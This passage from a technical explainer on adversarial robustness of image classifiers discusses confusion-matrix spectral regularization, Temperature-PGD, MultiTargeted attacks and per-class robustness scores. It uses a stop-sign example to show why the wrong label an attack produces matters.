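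Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, used the matrix itself in training. Each column of their matrix holds one true class's errors as shares of all its images, with zeros for correct labels, so the largest column total is the worst class's error rate. They penalize the matrix's spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch a vector. The justification is that

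worst-class error ≤ ν · spectral norm

where ν depends on the number of classes. For ten classes, ν can be as high as √10, or about 3.2, but it never exceeded 1.16 in a million random matrices. Real matrices can be much less even than random ones. If only one class had errors and they spread equally over the other nine labels, ν would have to be 3. Lowering the spectral norm is therefore a less reliable way to help a single weak class than the random matrices suggest.

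The penalty weights each cell by the product of one number for the source class and one for the destination. It therefore acts most strongly on errors from weak classes to labels that already receive many errors. Error counts don't change smoothly with the network's parameters, so Jin and colleagues calculate the training gradient from a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions in each cell are.

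They fine-tuned a TRADES network for two epochs with this penalty. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on the worst class rose from 23.2% to 36.3%, and average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. FAAL, an earlier method that also focuses on weak classes, reached 35.4% on the worst class and 52.5% on average.

These averages give a minimum for how much accuracy the other classes lost overall. Every class ended at 36.3% or higher, so the originally weakest class gained at least 13.1 points. All ten classes together gained only 9.5 points, so the other nine lost at least 3.6 points in total. On a stronger starting network, the worst class rose from 25.8% to 37.0% while the average fell from 56.2% to 54.7%. The other nine classes therefore lost at least 26.5 points in total, or about three points each on average.

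### Testing every wrong class

An untargeted attack can fail even when an allowed perturbation would produce a wrong label. Tian and colleagues found many such cases in a network trained with hypersphere embedding, which rescales the last layer much as SPAT does. The rescaling keeps the logits within a narrow range, so many wrong classes have similar probabilities and PGD moves the image towards all of them at once.

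Their alternative, Temperature-PGD, multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax, which concentrates the attack on the leading wrong classes. In the toy classifier from the first section, multiplying the logits by 5 would make "5" pull about 148 times as hard as "8", up from 2.7 times.

The hypersphere network's accuracy fell from 60.7% under PGD to 50.4% under Temperature-PGD with a constant of 50, so PGD had missed a possible error on at least one image in ten. Accuracy on deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%. On a network with standard adversarial training, Temperature-PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. SPAT also rescales the last layer, which may similarly explain why its accuracy fell from 58.33% under PGD-20 to 48.09% under AutoAttack.

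A more thorough test is to attack each image towards every wrong class in turn, as the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues does. This takes nine attacks per image for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet. The results can also fill a different kind of table, where each cell gives the share of a source class's images that attacks can get classified as a particular wrong class. One image may count in several cells, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

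Average robust accuracy does not show this detail. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class's robustness separately, based on how far the true class's probability exceeds the highest wrong one. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. Two of five ImageNet networks had a class with a score that rounded to 0.000. These networks must have misclassified nearly all of that class's images before any attack, or classified them correctly by only a tiny margin.

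A score for each class still doesn't show which wrong label an attack produces, and some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 attacked stop signs correctly. The first labels 95 of the others "give way" and 5 "speed limit 80", while the second labels 5 "give way" and 95 "speed limit 80". Both have a robust accuracy of 90% on stop signs, but the second makes the more dangerous mistake, "speed limit 80", 19 times as often.

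Even the first network might not be safe. If an untargeted attack stops once a sign is labelled "give way", we don't learn whether the same sign could also have been labelled "speed limit 80". If a targeted attack could turn 300 of the 1,000 signs into speed limits, an attacker could use it to try to cause a crash, even though there were only five such errors in the untargeted test.
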